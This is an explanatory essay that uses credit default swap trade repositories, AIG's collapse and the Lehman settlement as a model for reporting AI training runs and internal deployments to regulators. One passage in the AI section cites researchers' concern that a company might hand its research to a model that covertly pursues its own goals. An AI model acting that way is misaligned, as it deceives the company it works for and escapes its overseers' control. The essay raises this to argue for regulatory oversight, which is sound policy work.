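# Derivatives trade repositories as a model for reporting AI training runs and deployments to regulators

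## Credit default swaps, trade repositories and AI training runs

A trade repository is a central database of derivatives contracts. Banks, funds and companies send it the terms of their derivatives trades, and regulators read them there. Repositories began in the 2000s as a record-keeping service for dealers in credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made reporting to repositories mandatory. In 2025, lawmakers in the European Union and some American states began to require reports from the companies that train the largest AI models. The good and bad results of more than a decade of derivatives reporting are some guide to what AI reporting can achieve.

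### A swap on one bond

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as the price of a currency or whether a company defaults on its debt. In a credit default swap (CDS), one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower or security defaults. *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (Stulz, 2009) compares a CDS to an insurance policy with no deductible. The fee corresponds to the premium, and the notional amount (the face value used to calculate payments) corresponds to the policy limit.

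Carlson and Jacobson (2014), in the Cleveland Fed's *New Rules for Credit Default Swap Trading*, give a small example that a few extra numbers can complete. A fund manager holds a $10,000 bond from Corporation X and worries that X will fail. Bank A sells the manager protection for $200; let that be a yearly fee. Suppose X defaults after three years and its bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar. The manager has by then paid $600 in fees and holds a bond worth $4,000. Bank A owes the rest of the principal:

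payout = notional × (1 − recovery rate) = $10,000 × (1 − 0.4) = $6,000

If X never defaults, Bank A keeps the fees and pays nothing. Selling protection therefore looks like easy income as long as the borrower doesn't default.

Dealers quote the annual fee in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the notional amount, so the manager in the example pays 200. In mid-October 2026, five-year protection on the debt of Oracle, the cloud-computing company, cost a record 288 basis points, or $2.88 a year for every $100 of bonds, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

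A homeowner has to own a house to insure it, but anyone can buy a CDS on Ford without holding a Ford bond. Stulz compares the $36 billion of CDS notional outstanding on Ford Motor Company in May 2009 with the total debt of its automotive business at the end of 2008, $25.8 billion. This difference from insurance matters a good deal for regulators, because an outsider who knows exactly how much a company has borrowed still cannot tell how much money depends on its default.

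### Notional amount, net exposure and margin

Bank A may not want the whole risk of Corporation X, so in Carlson and Jacobson's example it buys $3,000 of protection from a hedge fund and another $3,000 from Bank B. Together with Bank A's original $10,000 contract, these have a gross notional amount of $16,000. The net notional amount, which counts only the protection held by the final buyer, is still $10,000, of which Bank A carries $4,000 and the other two sellers $3,000 each. The two measures can differ widely. In May 2014, Carlson and Jacobson report, CDS on the top 1,000 borrowers came to about $10.8 trillion gross and $848 billion net.

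Net exposure is what one party stands to lose after it sets offsetting contracts against each other. When X defaults, Bank A pays the manager $6,000, collects $1,800 each from the hedge fund and Bank B, and loses $2,400. Its loss stays at $2,400 only if both of them pay. If Bank B has failed by then, Bank A loses $4,200, and if the hedge fund has failed too, it loses $6,000. Traders call the risk that the other party to a contract won't pay counterparty risk. The manager has dealt only with Bank A but depends on Bank A's contracts with the hedge fund and Bank B, which the manager has never seen and has no right to see.

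For most derivatives, the notional amount greatly overstates what is at stake. In an interest rate swap, for example, it is used only to calculate interest payments, and the principal never changes hands. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter, 2025) points out that in a CDS, by contrast, the notional amount is the potential payout. The paper also discusses a contract's market value, which is what it would cost to replace the contract at today's prices. At the end of 2025, the world's CDS had a notional amount of $11.0 trillion and a gross market value of $273.7 billion, about 2.5 percent of the notional amount, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a research note from ISDA, the industry's trade association. Sellers would owe the full notional amount only if every borrower defaulted and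 creditors recovered nothing. A regulator needs both figures, because a seller gets into trouble when the market value of its contracts starts rising toward their notional amount.

Margin is collateral that a party posts against such price movements. Suppose a seller had promised to cover $10 million of Oracle debt at the October price, for $288,000 a year. By December 4, 2026, the price had risen to 384.87 basis points, according to a Reuters report relayed in BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, so a new seller would have earned $384,870 a year for the same promise. Oracle had not defaulted, but the first seller had still lost money, because getting out of the contract would mean paying someone else the higher price. Variation margin is the cash that the losing side hands over as the contract's market value changes. Initial margin is extra collateral that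 a party posts at the outset in case it fails and the other side needs time to replace the contract. A seller who posts neither can keep collecting fees until the borrower defaults, and only then will the buyer learn whether the seller can pay.

Margin can itself cause a default, because variation margin is due quickly and a party that misses a payment is in default even if it could have met its obligations given another month.

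### Exchanges, clearing houses and repositories

The manager in the example bought protection over the counter, by calling a few dealers and agreeing terms privately with one of them. Shares mostly trade on an exchange, which runs an order book and matches offers to buy with offers to sell, so that traders can see prices and volumes. The exchange helps people find a trade, and a clearing house then handles the obligations the trade creates.

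A clearing house, or central counterparty, steps between the two sides of a contract. European Union law, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)484*, describes it as "becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer". The single contract between the manager and Bank A becomes two, one between the manager and the clearing house and one between the clearing house and Bank A. If Bank A fails, the clearing house still owes the manager the payout. If Bank A also clears its purchases from the hedge fund and Bank B, all three of its positions have the same counterparty and can be combined into a single net sale of $4,000. The clearing house collects margin from everyone, and its own net position is zero because it owes on one side what it can claim on the other. The drawback is that many contracts now depend on one institution.

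The Banque de France's *Trade repositories* (2018) describes a trade repository as infrastructure that manages and stores data about transactions without processing them. Unlike a clearing house, it doesn't guarantee payments or hold margin. A clearing house that stopped working for a day could expose its members to serious losses, but if a repository stopped, every contract would still stand. A repository can make the market safer only when somebody reads the records and acts on them. The readers the Banque de France has in mind are central banks that want a consolidated view of risk, supervisors who follow the exposures of particular banks, and market regulators looking for manipulation. It adds that inaccurate or incomplete data could mislead them.

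A regulator could also ask clearing houses for their records, but these leave out every trade that the parties chose not to clear, or could not clear because its terms were too unusual. ISDA puts the share of CDS notional that faced a clearing house at 70.2 percent at the end of 2025. But clearing turns one contract into two, so cleared trades can count double in the total. If the parties clear a fraction *x* of their trades, the share in the statistics is 2*x*/(1 + *x*), and 70.2 percent corresponds to an *x* of only 54 percent. ISDA treats 54 percent as a minimum, since some trades start at the clearing house and do not count twice. Depending on how many cleared trades were counted twice, between 30 and 46 percent of the market is therefore visible only to the parties and to a repository.

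### Training runs, compute and internal deployment

An AI model of the kind the new laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces the model from data. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

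Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually achieved × seconds of running time

A company has to settle most of these quantities when it plans a run, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before it knows what the finished model can do. This makes it attractive to use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Some laws use one, alone or with the company's revenue, to define a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the largest general-purpose models.

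Training compute, like the notional amount of a swap, is a measure of size that is fairly easy to state. But while the notional amount of a credit default swap caps what the seller can owe, the amount of training compute sets no upper limit on the harm a model might do. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may also be good at quite different things.

A developer can release a model to customers or the public, use it inside the company, or do both. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when people are still building the system and it does no useful work yet. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use nearly the same definition. They expect the most advanced systems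 to appear inside the companies first and think some may never be released.

The internal version of a model can be quite different from the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies often use for research. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch new training runs. Companies already use AI internally as a matter of routine for some tasks. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI had generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code.

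A public release leaves evidence even if the developer reports nothing, because customers complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors examine the product. Internal deployment leaves no evidence of this kind. A swap has a date on which two parties agreed to it, but an internal deployment may have no clear beginning, because engineers may keep retraining the system and connecting it to other tools without a launch date.

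### What the state has to be told

A bank knows which credit default swaps it has sold, and an AI developer can find out which models its staff are running and with what permissions. Other people bear part of the risk in both cases, but neither the bank nor the developer has enough reason to share this information with them or anyone else.

Carlson and Jacobson summarize a model by Viral Acharya and Alberto Bisin that explains fairly precisely why this goes wrong for swaps. Suppose Bank A sells the same $10,000 of protection to ten managers. Each further sale makes the earlier promises a little less reliable, but no manager can see the other nine contracts, so none can demand a lower fee for the weaker promise. The bank collects the income from every sale but bears only part of the cost, so it sells too much. Acharya and Bisin call this a counterparty risk externality. In the failures of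 2008, such costs spread well beyond the parties to the contracts.

The case for AI reporting rests more on forecasts. Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A company might hand its research to a model that covertly pursues its own goals, or it might use internal models to gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing. They acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether companies use their internal systems with little scrutiny. A skeptic can fairly reply that this is a weak basis for a new legal duty, but the evidence is missing partly because companies don't report this information. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

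The state should not necessarily ask for everything or publish what it gets. Banks resist sharing their positions because the data could reveal how they do business, and Carlson and Jacobson warn that showing every position to every trader could drive many institutions out of the market. A trade repository is a compromise that gives regulators the details but publishes only totals. AI developers also have trade secrets, and the state must decide who has to report what, and when.

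Any system that carries out such a decision needs five things, and a gap in one can waste the work done on the others.

1. A duty. A law or an agreement has to name who reports, whether that is one party to a swap, both parties, or the developer of a model.
2. A trigger, which makes a particular report due. Signing a trade is one. For AI it might be a training run that crosses a compute threshold, the first internal use of a model, or a critical safety incident, meaning an event that a law lists as reportable to an authority.
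3. A record that someone can check. Reports have to use the same terms and units if anyone is to add them up, and there should be some second source to hold them against. Each party to a swap has its own copy of the deal. A developer describing its own internal model has no counterparty.
4. A holder with rules of access. Some institution keeps the reports, and the rules settle which officials may open them, how quickly, and whether an authority in another country may look.
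5. A use. Somebody has to have the time, the skill and the legal power to act on what the reports contain.

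## How the bilateral market hid exposures before 2008

Before 2008, the buyer and seller of a credit default swap each kept a record of the trade, and the two records did not always agree. No American law required either party to send a copy to someone who could combine it with the records of all other swaps. This secrecy followed from the ordinary way of making a trade and required no planning.

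### What each party learned from a trade

Stulz gives the example of a hedge fund manager who wants to buy $10 million of protection on a bank. The manager calls three dealers, say Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Natixis, and accepts Natixis's price. The two losing dealers know that somebody wants protection on that bank, but not the final price or who sold the protection, and other market participants learn nothing.

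Natixis doesn't want to keep the risk, so it buys the same protection from UBS. UBS buys it from Goldman Sachs, and Goldman Sachs buys it from a second hedge fund, which is willing to keep the risk. One transfer of $10 million of risk has produced four contracts with a total notional amount of $40 million. The manager never finds out that the second hedge fund is the final seller.

Two firms that regularly trade swaps with each other settle most of the legal terms in advance, in a master agreement that covers all their later trades. GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, lists events of default, early termination, transfers and netting among the subjects of such an agreement. The parties negotiate the price, notional amount, maturity and collateral separately for each trade. A master agreement lets Natixis set what it owes UBS against what UBS owes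 Natixis, but it doesn't show Natixis what UBS owes anyone else.

After traders agree on a deal, their back offices have to check that both firms recorded the same terms. One might have recorded $10 million and the other $20 million. For years a clerk at the dealer typed up a confirmation and faxed it to the other party, where another clerk compared it with the firm's own record, signed it and faxed it back. Market participants told GAO that they were still confirming up to 85 percent of trades by hand in 2004. The average large firm's weekly trades then rose from 644 to 1,450 within a year, and the clerks fell behind. At the end of September 2005, the 14 biggest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made that month, and 41 percent of these were over 90 days old.

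The dealers had generally entered the trades in their own risk systems, so they had a fair idea of their own positions. Only two of the eight dealers GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more through an error in the backlog. They were also lucky that only seven American borrowers with CDS on their debt had defaulted between 2005 and GAO's report. But a regulator trying to collect the market's contracts in 2005 would have found that a great many had no agreed version.

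Collateral terms were also private and varied a good deal. Stulz cites an industry survey in which 63 percent of derivatives contracts had a collateral agreement in 2007, up from 30 percent in 2003. Dealers usually made hedge funds post collateral at the start. Williams (2009) reports in *Systemic Risk*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, that firms with high credit ratings, including a subsidiary of the insurer AIG, initially posted no collateral but had to post it if rating agencies later downgraded them. A buyer knew the conditions in its own contract but not how many other buyers could demand cash on the same day.

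Finally, a hedge fund that wanted to leave a five-year swap early could pay the dealer a termination fee or transfer its side of the contract to another firm. The master agreement required the dealer's written consent to a transfer, but some funds didn't ask, and dealers accepted the transfers afterward to keep the business. A dealer often learned of a new counterparty only when a payment arrived from a different firm. Payments were quarterly, so this could take 90 days or more, and some of the world's largest banks went months without knowing who was on the other side of some of their contracts. The new party was usually another dealer, and safer than the fund it replaced, which limited the danger.

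### Five buyers and a ring

Suppose a seller with $8 billion of capital sells $10 billion of protection on one borrower to each of five dealers and posts no collateral. Each dealer can see its own contract and the seller's capital. If the borrower defaults and creditors recover 40 percent, the seller will owe that dealer $6 billion, which is less than $8 billion, so the seller looks sound. All five dealers do this calculation and reach the same answer. But the seller has sold $50 billion of protection, and the default costs it

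5 × $6 billion = $30 billion

The seller is $22 billion short. If the dealers divide its capital equally, each gets $1.6 billion, or about 27 cents for every dollar the seller promised.

A supervisor could notice the problem by comparing the books of any two of these dealers and finding the same seller in both. The two dealers' contracts add up to a $12 billion payout, which is already more than the seller has. But a supervisor who examines one bank at a time has no reason to make that comparison.

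If the contracts require collateral in the form of variation margin, the seller can run out of money before the borrower misses a payment. Suppose the market value of the protection rises to 16 percent of the notional amount. Each dealer calls for $1.6 billion, which seems manageable for a firm with $8 billion, but the five calls together take everything the seller has.

Suppose dealer A sells dealer B $10 billion of protection on a borrower, B sells the same protection to dealer C, and C sells it to A. The contracts have a gross notional amount of $30 billion. But each dealer has bought and sold $10 billion of protection, so if the borrower defaults, each pays out $6 billion, collects the same amount and is no worse off.

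Master agreements can't shrink this ring, because each pair of dealers has only one contract, with nothing to offset it. Only someone who can see all three contracts can cancel them. Until then, the ring is harmless only as long as all three dealers survive. If A fails, B must still pay C in full but has to claim its own $6 billion alongside A's other creditors. By 2007, GAO reports, dealers and their customers were already using automated "tear-up" services, which matched offsetting positions across many firms and ended them. In 2008, a Federal Reserve initiative led dealers and investors to work together to replace redundant CDS contracts with fewer new ones, a process called compression. By the end of October, according to New York Fed figures that Williams cites, compression had reduced the notional amount of outstanding CDS by more than a third.

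An authority cannot tell a disaster from a ring of this kind using only a gross total. It needs to know who has sold what to whom, or at least each firm's net position on each borrower.

### What the authorities had

American regulators had little power to demand records of private derivatives trades. In 1999 a working group of federal financial regulators recommended leaving private deals between sophisticated parties outside oversight, and Congress largely agreed in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. Williams explains that the act removed over-the-counter credit default swaps from the jurisdiction of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could still pursue fraud, but in general could not write record-keeping or reporting rules for swaps that firms traded outside a registered broker-dealer. SEC officials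 complained that they got incomplete and inconsistent records when they investigated suspicious trades.

The deregulation also barred state insurance regulators from treating swaps as insurance. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, believed insurance rules would have forced AIG to hold adequate reserves. Britain's CDS market was about as large as the American one, but its Financial Services Authority had jurisdiction over most CDS and could collect information about them. Williams found that the agency still did most of its CDS work jointly with the Americans, on matters such as confirmations and settlement.

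Surveys showed roughly how large the market was. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, put the notional amount at $6 trillion in 2004 and $57 trillion in June 2008. Its figures contained no names, and Stulz points out that surveys may count some contracts twice. The seller with five buyers would have added $50 billion to the 2008 total, or less than 0.1%.

Supervisors knew more about individual banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, received quarterly filings and had on-site examiners who looked at derivatives activity every day. The SEC monitored the big investment banks, mostly through group-wide figures. Every major dealer belonged to a group with some kind of supervisor, and dealers were party to most trades, so the supervisors together could in principle have examined most of the market. But no single supervisor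 had authority over all the participants, and Williams could not establish how far any supervisor routinely monitored the unregulated participants.

The regulators' most successful intervention was on paperwork. On September 15, 2005, the New York Fed met with the major dealers and their supervisors from several countries to discuss confirmations and transfers (*Statement Regarding Meeting on Credit Derivatives*, 2005). A dealer that refused unauthorized transfers on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, so the regulators had to get all the dealers to act at once. The dealers set targets and adopted a protocol that required consent before a transfer. They also sent staff to go through trades in person with another firm's staff until their records matched. By October 2006, GAO reports, they had cut the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days by 94 percent, from 97,650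 to 5,558. The number rose to 11,940 by March 2007, when trading was much heavier and four more dealers were submitting data. According to Stulz, JPMorgan Chase still found many unconfirmed swaps at Bear Stearns when it took over the failing investment bank in 2008.

The dealers agreed to send monthly data to a company called Markit, which combined the figures to protect each firm's confidentiality before passing them to the regulators. The data covered backlogs and trading volumes, but not how much protection anyone had bought or sold. The New York Fed could therefore use it to track the dealers' progress with their paperwork, but not to work out what they owed one another.

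The dealers also promised to help build a central electronic record. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes trades in American stocks and bonds, opened its Trade Information Warehouse in November 2006. This was the first trade repository for credit default swaps, and participation was voluntary. Chris Childs, a DTCC managing director, recalls in the company's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that the warehouse existed "purely to facilitate payments and transaction processing" and not to inform regulators.

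By early 2009 the warehouse held most CDS contracts, but Williams describes serious gaps. The warehouse could not fully record customized contracts that computers could not confirm, such as swaps on complex mortgage securities. DTCC thought it had a large share of the market but couldn't be sure, because nobody knew how big the market was. No regulator checked the data, and none could require a hedge fund or an insurer's subsidiary to report its trades.

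### AIG

The gap for mortgage securities mattered greatly for American International Group (AIG), an insurer with customers in more than 130 countries. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold protection on the safest slices of large pools of debt. Banks create such slices by pooling loans or bonds and ranking the investors who receive the income. The top slice, called super-senior, loses money only after losses have used up all the slices below it. If the pool consists of bonds or slices of other pools, the result is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

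Stulz reports that, as of June 30, 2008, AIG had sold a net $411 billion of protection on super-senior slices. Of this, $55.1 billion covered CDOs that contained subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). AIG apparently did not buy offsetting protection, as a dealer would have. The buyers could demand collateral if the CDOs fell in value or if AIG's credit rating dropped, and in 2008 both happened. By August, AIG had $26.2 billion of unrealized losses on its swaps and had posted $16.5 billion of collateral. On September 15, the rating agencies downgraded the company. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review of the government's rescue, found that AIG then needed another $20 billion to post collateral and end contracts. Like the seller whose five buyers all call for margin, AIG could run out of cash even if the debt it had insured had not defaulted.

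AIG's annual reports described its super-senior business and gave the total amount of credit default swaps it had sold, according to *September 2008*, the chapter on the AIG rescue in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. But readers could not tell from that total how much cash the buyers might demand in a bad week.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal regulator of savings banks, could have asked AIG about its swaps, because AIG owned a small savings bank and this made OTS the supervisor of the entire group. But the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress created to monitor the financial rescues, found that OTS had focused mainly on protecting the savings bank, which held 0.14 percent of the group's assets. In January 2007 a French regulator accepted OTS's supervision as equivalent to European supervision, which exempted the London-based Financial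 Products from most oversight in Britain and the rest of Europe. OTS carried out a limited review of the swaps that July and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. A week later Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. John Reich, a former director of OTS, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG's liability on its swaps was.

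Other officials each knew about part of AIG's problems. AIG's life insurers had been lending securities for cash and investing the cash in mortgage securities. In November 2007 the Texas insurance regulator told OTS privately that losses were building up in this business. By then OTS was worried about how AIG valued the CDOs behind its swaps, but according to the state regulator, OTS did not mention this. GAO found no sign that either regulator had told the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

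The Fed did not supervise AIG, and the New York Fed followed the company mostly through public information. GAO's chronology shows how the New York Fed's knowledge of the company grew.

| Date | What the New York Fed had |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2007 | A market update on rumors of a multibillion-dollar mortgage write-down |
| January 2, 2008 | A private research firm's estimates of AIG's losses, including those on CDS |
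| February 11 | A staff memo noting large CDS and CDO losses |
| August 11 | A first meeting with OTS staff about AIG, which the bank had "long sought" |
| September 2 | A staff memo describing AIG's cash position as precarious |
| September 12 | Its first nonpublic information from AIG, pointing to "potentially fatal" cash problems |
| September 14 | Estimates that AIG needed between $35 billion and $124 billion |

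On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve Board authorized a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. With later help from the Treasury, the government's total commitment reached $182.3 billion.

The Fed had thus known for seven months that AIG was losing heavily on credit default swaps, but it did not know how quickly the losses could lead to demands for cash. AIG's management knew little more. Potential investors who reviewed AIG's accounts on the weekend of September 13 told GAO that the company did not understand its own cash needs, which it had first estimated a day or two earlier at $20 billion to $40 billion.

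The buyers of AIG's protection had better information, but only about their own contracts. Goldman Sachs says that it valued its positions every day and that AIG sometimes failed to provide enough collateral. It therefore spent over $100 million on protection against AIG defaulting, mainly through other credit default swaps. This was sensible, but it moved the risk to other sellers, and Goldman Sachs had no duty to tell a regulator why it was buying. GAO later suggested that regulators could study collateral disputes to identify firms in trouble.

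### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the day of AIG's downgrade. Other firms had bought and sold protection on Lehman's debt, and Lehman was also a large dealer in swaps. These risks were separate, so the market's good experience with one is little evidence about the other.

In early October 2008 the *Financial Times* quoted an analyst who thought there might be $400 billion of credit protection on Lehman's debt. Lehman's bonds turned out to be nearly worthless, so sellers of protection had to pay 91.375 cents on the dollar. On $400 billion that would have been about $366 billion, and nobody could say which firms would owe it. But DTCC's warehouse held only $72 billion of contracts on Lehman, for which the payouts came to about $66 billion before netting. Most of that cancelled out because many firms had both bought and sold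 protection. Finextra's *DTCC completes Lehman Brothers credit event processing*, which carries DTCC's announcement, reports that net sellers paid net buyers about $5.2 billion and that the dealers' part of the settlement went through on October 21 without incident.

Williams gives a higher figure, about $21 billion after bilateral netting. The two numbers probably describe different stages of the same calculation, because netting across all firms removes rings of offsetting contracts that netting between pairs of firms leaves in place. A DTCC statement from before the settlement, published by DerivSource, describes both steps. Net payments were also small relative to the contracts in the other defaults that autumn. DeMaria and Collazo report in *Trade Information Warehouse*, a DTCC article, that eight defaults in October and November, including Lehman's, involved $196 billion of contracts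 and only $12 billion of net payments.

So DTCC could use the warehouse to correct a rumor, although it had not built it for that. Childs recalls that DTCC staff could see the press was wrongly using gross figures instead of net ones. But five weeks passed between the bankruptcy and the settlement, and the contracts outside the warehouse were never counted. Stulz accepts that nobody can know how large they were.

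The $5.2 billion also leaves out Lehman's role as a dealer. Firms that had bought protection *from* Lehman lost it and had to find another seller in a panicking market, and the smooth settlement in October did not help them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month before the collapse, the New York Fed was still trying to learn what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created.

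### Whether secrecy caused the losses

Stulz concludes that credit default swaps (CDS) did not cause the dramatic events of the crisis, and he makes a good case. Participants told him that much of the CDS market stayed fairly liquid for at least the first year, from July 2007 to July 2008. CDS on Lehman settled smoothly after its default, one of the largest in history. The notional amounts that frightened people were far larger than the exposures left after netting. JPMorgan Chase had almost $8 trillion of CDS in 2008, but at the end of the year, replacing the contracts on which others owed it money would have cost only $44 billion after netting and collateral, compared with its shareholders' equity of $166 billion. Lehman and Bear Stearns failed because creditors thought the firms' assets were worth less than their debts.

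Stulz argues that the swaps were only part of the trouble, even at AIG. The company wrote down its own investments by $32 billion, more than it had lost on its swaps. Rating agencies had given the CDO slices their top grade, and debt with that grade had almost never defaulted, so both AIG and OTS could reasonably think the risk was small. On this account, the disaster came from an enormous bet on American housing that nearly everyone believed was safe, and publishing the bet would not have changed anyone's mind. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, went further. He complained that the commission had searched diligently and never found evidence that unregulated derivatives, CDS in particular, were a significant factor (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

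The commission's majority disagreed, but did not blame secrecy for everything. It concluded that a lack of transparency had made the panic worse, and wrote that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated." It also rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked the power to act. That finding supports Stulz's argument, because if OTS had the authority to examine AIG's swaps and dismissed the risk, more data would not necessarily have changed its conclusion.

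Stulz is largely right about the origin of the losses. The mortgages would have gone bad whether or not anyone had a list of the swaps, and AIG lost $32 billion on securities that it owned, separately from its swaps. But his comparison of the two losses understates the swaps' role in the collapse, because AIG failed for lack of cash. State insurance regulators told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they could have wound down the securities lending business gradually if the troubles at Financial Products had not started a run on it. The regulators had an interest in saying so, because they had supervised that business. Their account is consistent with the timing of the run, though, as borrowers demanded about $24 billion of their cash back between September 12 and 30.

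There is better evidence that secrecy spread fear and delayed the authorities. For weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, people could only guess how much sellers would have to pay, and some guesses were many times too high. Stulz himself lists the limited transparency of dealers' exposures among the reasons one dealer's failure could set off a run on others. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the panic came from uncertainty about swaps and how much from the failures of large firms.

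The Fed first received nonpublic information about AIG four days before it had to approve the loan. With a record of the company's contracts, Fed staff could have asked in February 2008 the questions they asked in September. That record would have had to be better than the warehouse, which could not fully capture swaps on CDOs and could not compel AIG Financial Products to report, a weakness that mandatory reporting was later meant to fix. It would also have had to include collateral terms as well as notional amounts, since AIG had already been publishing its notional total for years. From the collateral terms, an official could have calculated how much cash AIG would need if its rating fell by two or three notches, while there was still time to raise it.

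## What the 2010 reforms required and how a trade is reported

In September 2009, a year after Lehman's bankruptcy, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Pittsburgh and promised to reform the over-the-counter derivatives market. Speaking as a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), O'Malia (2014), in *Disruptive Data*, listed the four commitments that came out of this:

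1. Firms report their trades to trade repositories.
2. They trade standardized contracts on exchanges or electronic platforms.
3. They clear standardized contracts through clearing houses.
4. They hold more capital and post more margin against contracts that they don't clear.

Only the first commitment covers every over-the-counter contract. A clearing house can handle only contracts that are fairly uniform and easy to price, and AIG's swaps on mortgage CDOs were neither. Under the new rules AIG could still have sold them privately, but it would have faced margin requirements, and someone would have had to report each contract.

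### Two laws and their start dates

In the United States, Congress put the commitments into Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) cites section 727 for swaps, which the CFTC oversees, and section 763(i) for security-based swaps, which the SEC oversees. Both sections require firms to report every trade to a swap data repository, the American term for a trade repository, and require the agencies to make price and trading data public.

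Under this division, a CDS on a broad index of borrowers is a swap, but a CDS on one company is a security-based swap.

The CFTC published its main rule, *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012), in January 2012. The rule took effect on March 13, and dealers began reporting around the end of the year. The SEC adopted its rules in 2015 and 2016, but firms didn't have to start reporting under them until November 8, 2021. The SEC now regulates the kind of contract that caused the most anxiety in 2008, those on Lehman's debt and on single slices of mortgage CDOs. Mandatory reporting of CDS on a single company therefore began in the US just over thirteen years after Lehman failed. Until then, DTCC's voluntary warehouse was the main central record of these contracts.

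In 2019 the SEC announced that it would not penalize firms for departing from certain parts of its rules that differed from the CFTC's. The two agencies say the whole market relies on this promise, which runs until November 2029. Firms therefore report security-based swaps in much the same form as other swaps.

The EU adopted the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) on July 4, 2012. Reporting began on February 12, 2014, and the Banque de France notes that it applied to all derivatives. This includes exchange-traded derivatives, which American swap reporting leaves out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorizes and supervises the repositories.

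The US and the EU have both since overhauled their rules. O'Malia complained in 2014 that the first American rules did not prescribe standard fields or formats, so firms sent different types of messages and CFTC staff could not easily add them up. The staff had issued their first common definitions, 30 data elements for CDS, only in August 2013. The CFTC rewrote its rules in 2020 and put a full technical standard into effect in 2022. The EU's rewrite, EMIR Refit, went live in April 2024 (Finberg, S&P Global, 2025). Firms then had to convert about 12 million open contracts, or 36 percent of the total, to the new format. ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) shows that only 2 percent of these were still unconverted by February 2025.

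O'Malia thought that setting standards "should have been the foundation" of the CFTC's rules. He was right that starting without them caused problems, but waiting has a drawback too. Firms could report to the SEC in a format they already knew from the CFTC, but the SEC went almost nine years longer than the CFTC without compulsory reports.

### One swap from signature to expiry

Suppose that on a Monday an American investment fund buys five years of protection on $10 million of Corporation X's debt. The seller is Bank A, a registered dealer, and the price is 200 basis points, or $200,000 a year. The two agree by phone and do not clear the trade.

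American rules make one party responsible for the report. Under the CFTC's ranking, a registered dealer always reports when it trades with a client (ISDA 2015). "Major swap participants", which are firms that are not dealers but have very large positions, rank next. When two dealers trade with each other, they agree on which of them will report. The SEC has a similar ranking, so Bank A reports this trade and the fund does not have to report. Bank A may hire another company to send the file but remains responsible for it.

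If the two parties had traded a CFTC swap on an electronic platform, the platform would have had to report it. Under the SEC's rules, a platform reports only trades that will be sent to a clearing house.

Bank A has about a day to report the trade. The SEC's rules allow 24 hours, while the CFTC's rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives platforms until the end of the next business day. The CFTC originally asked for reports "as soon as technologically practicable", but in 2020 it gave dealers, platforms and clearing houses the later deadline. The delay matters little to a regulator who wants to see how risk builds up over weeks, and it gives firms time to catch mistakes.

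The main contents of Bank A's report look like this:

| Part of the report | What Bank A enters |
|---|---|
| Parties | Codes for Bank A as seller and the fund as buyer |
| Trade | A code for this contract and the time of the deal |
| Product | A code for a CDS on Corporation X's debt |
| Price | 200 basis points a year |
| Notional amount | $10,000,000 |
| Dates | Start date, and an end date five years later |
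| Clearing | Not cleared |
| Valuation | The contract's current market value, and when and how Bank A calculated it |
| Collateral | Whether the parties exchange margin, and how much each has posted and collected |

The CFTC's full list has up to 128 fields, of which eight are about valuation and 15 about collateral. In *Comments on Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, joins ISDA in proposing to delete 43 fields, including 14 of the 15 on collateral. They argue that a dealer and its client calculate margin on their whole portfolio of contracts, so a figure attached to a single swap means little.

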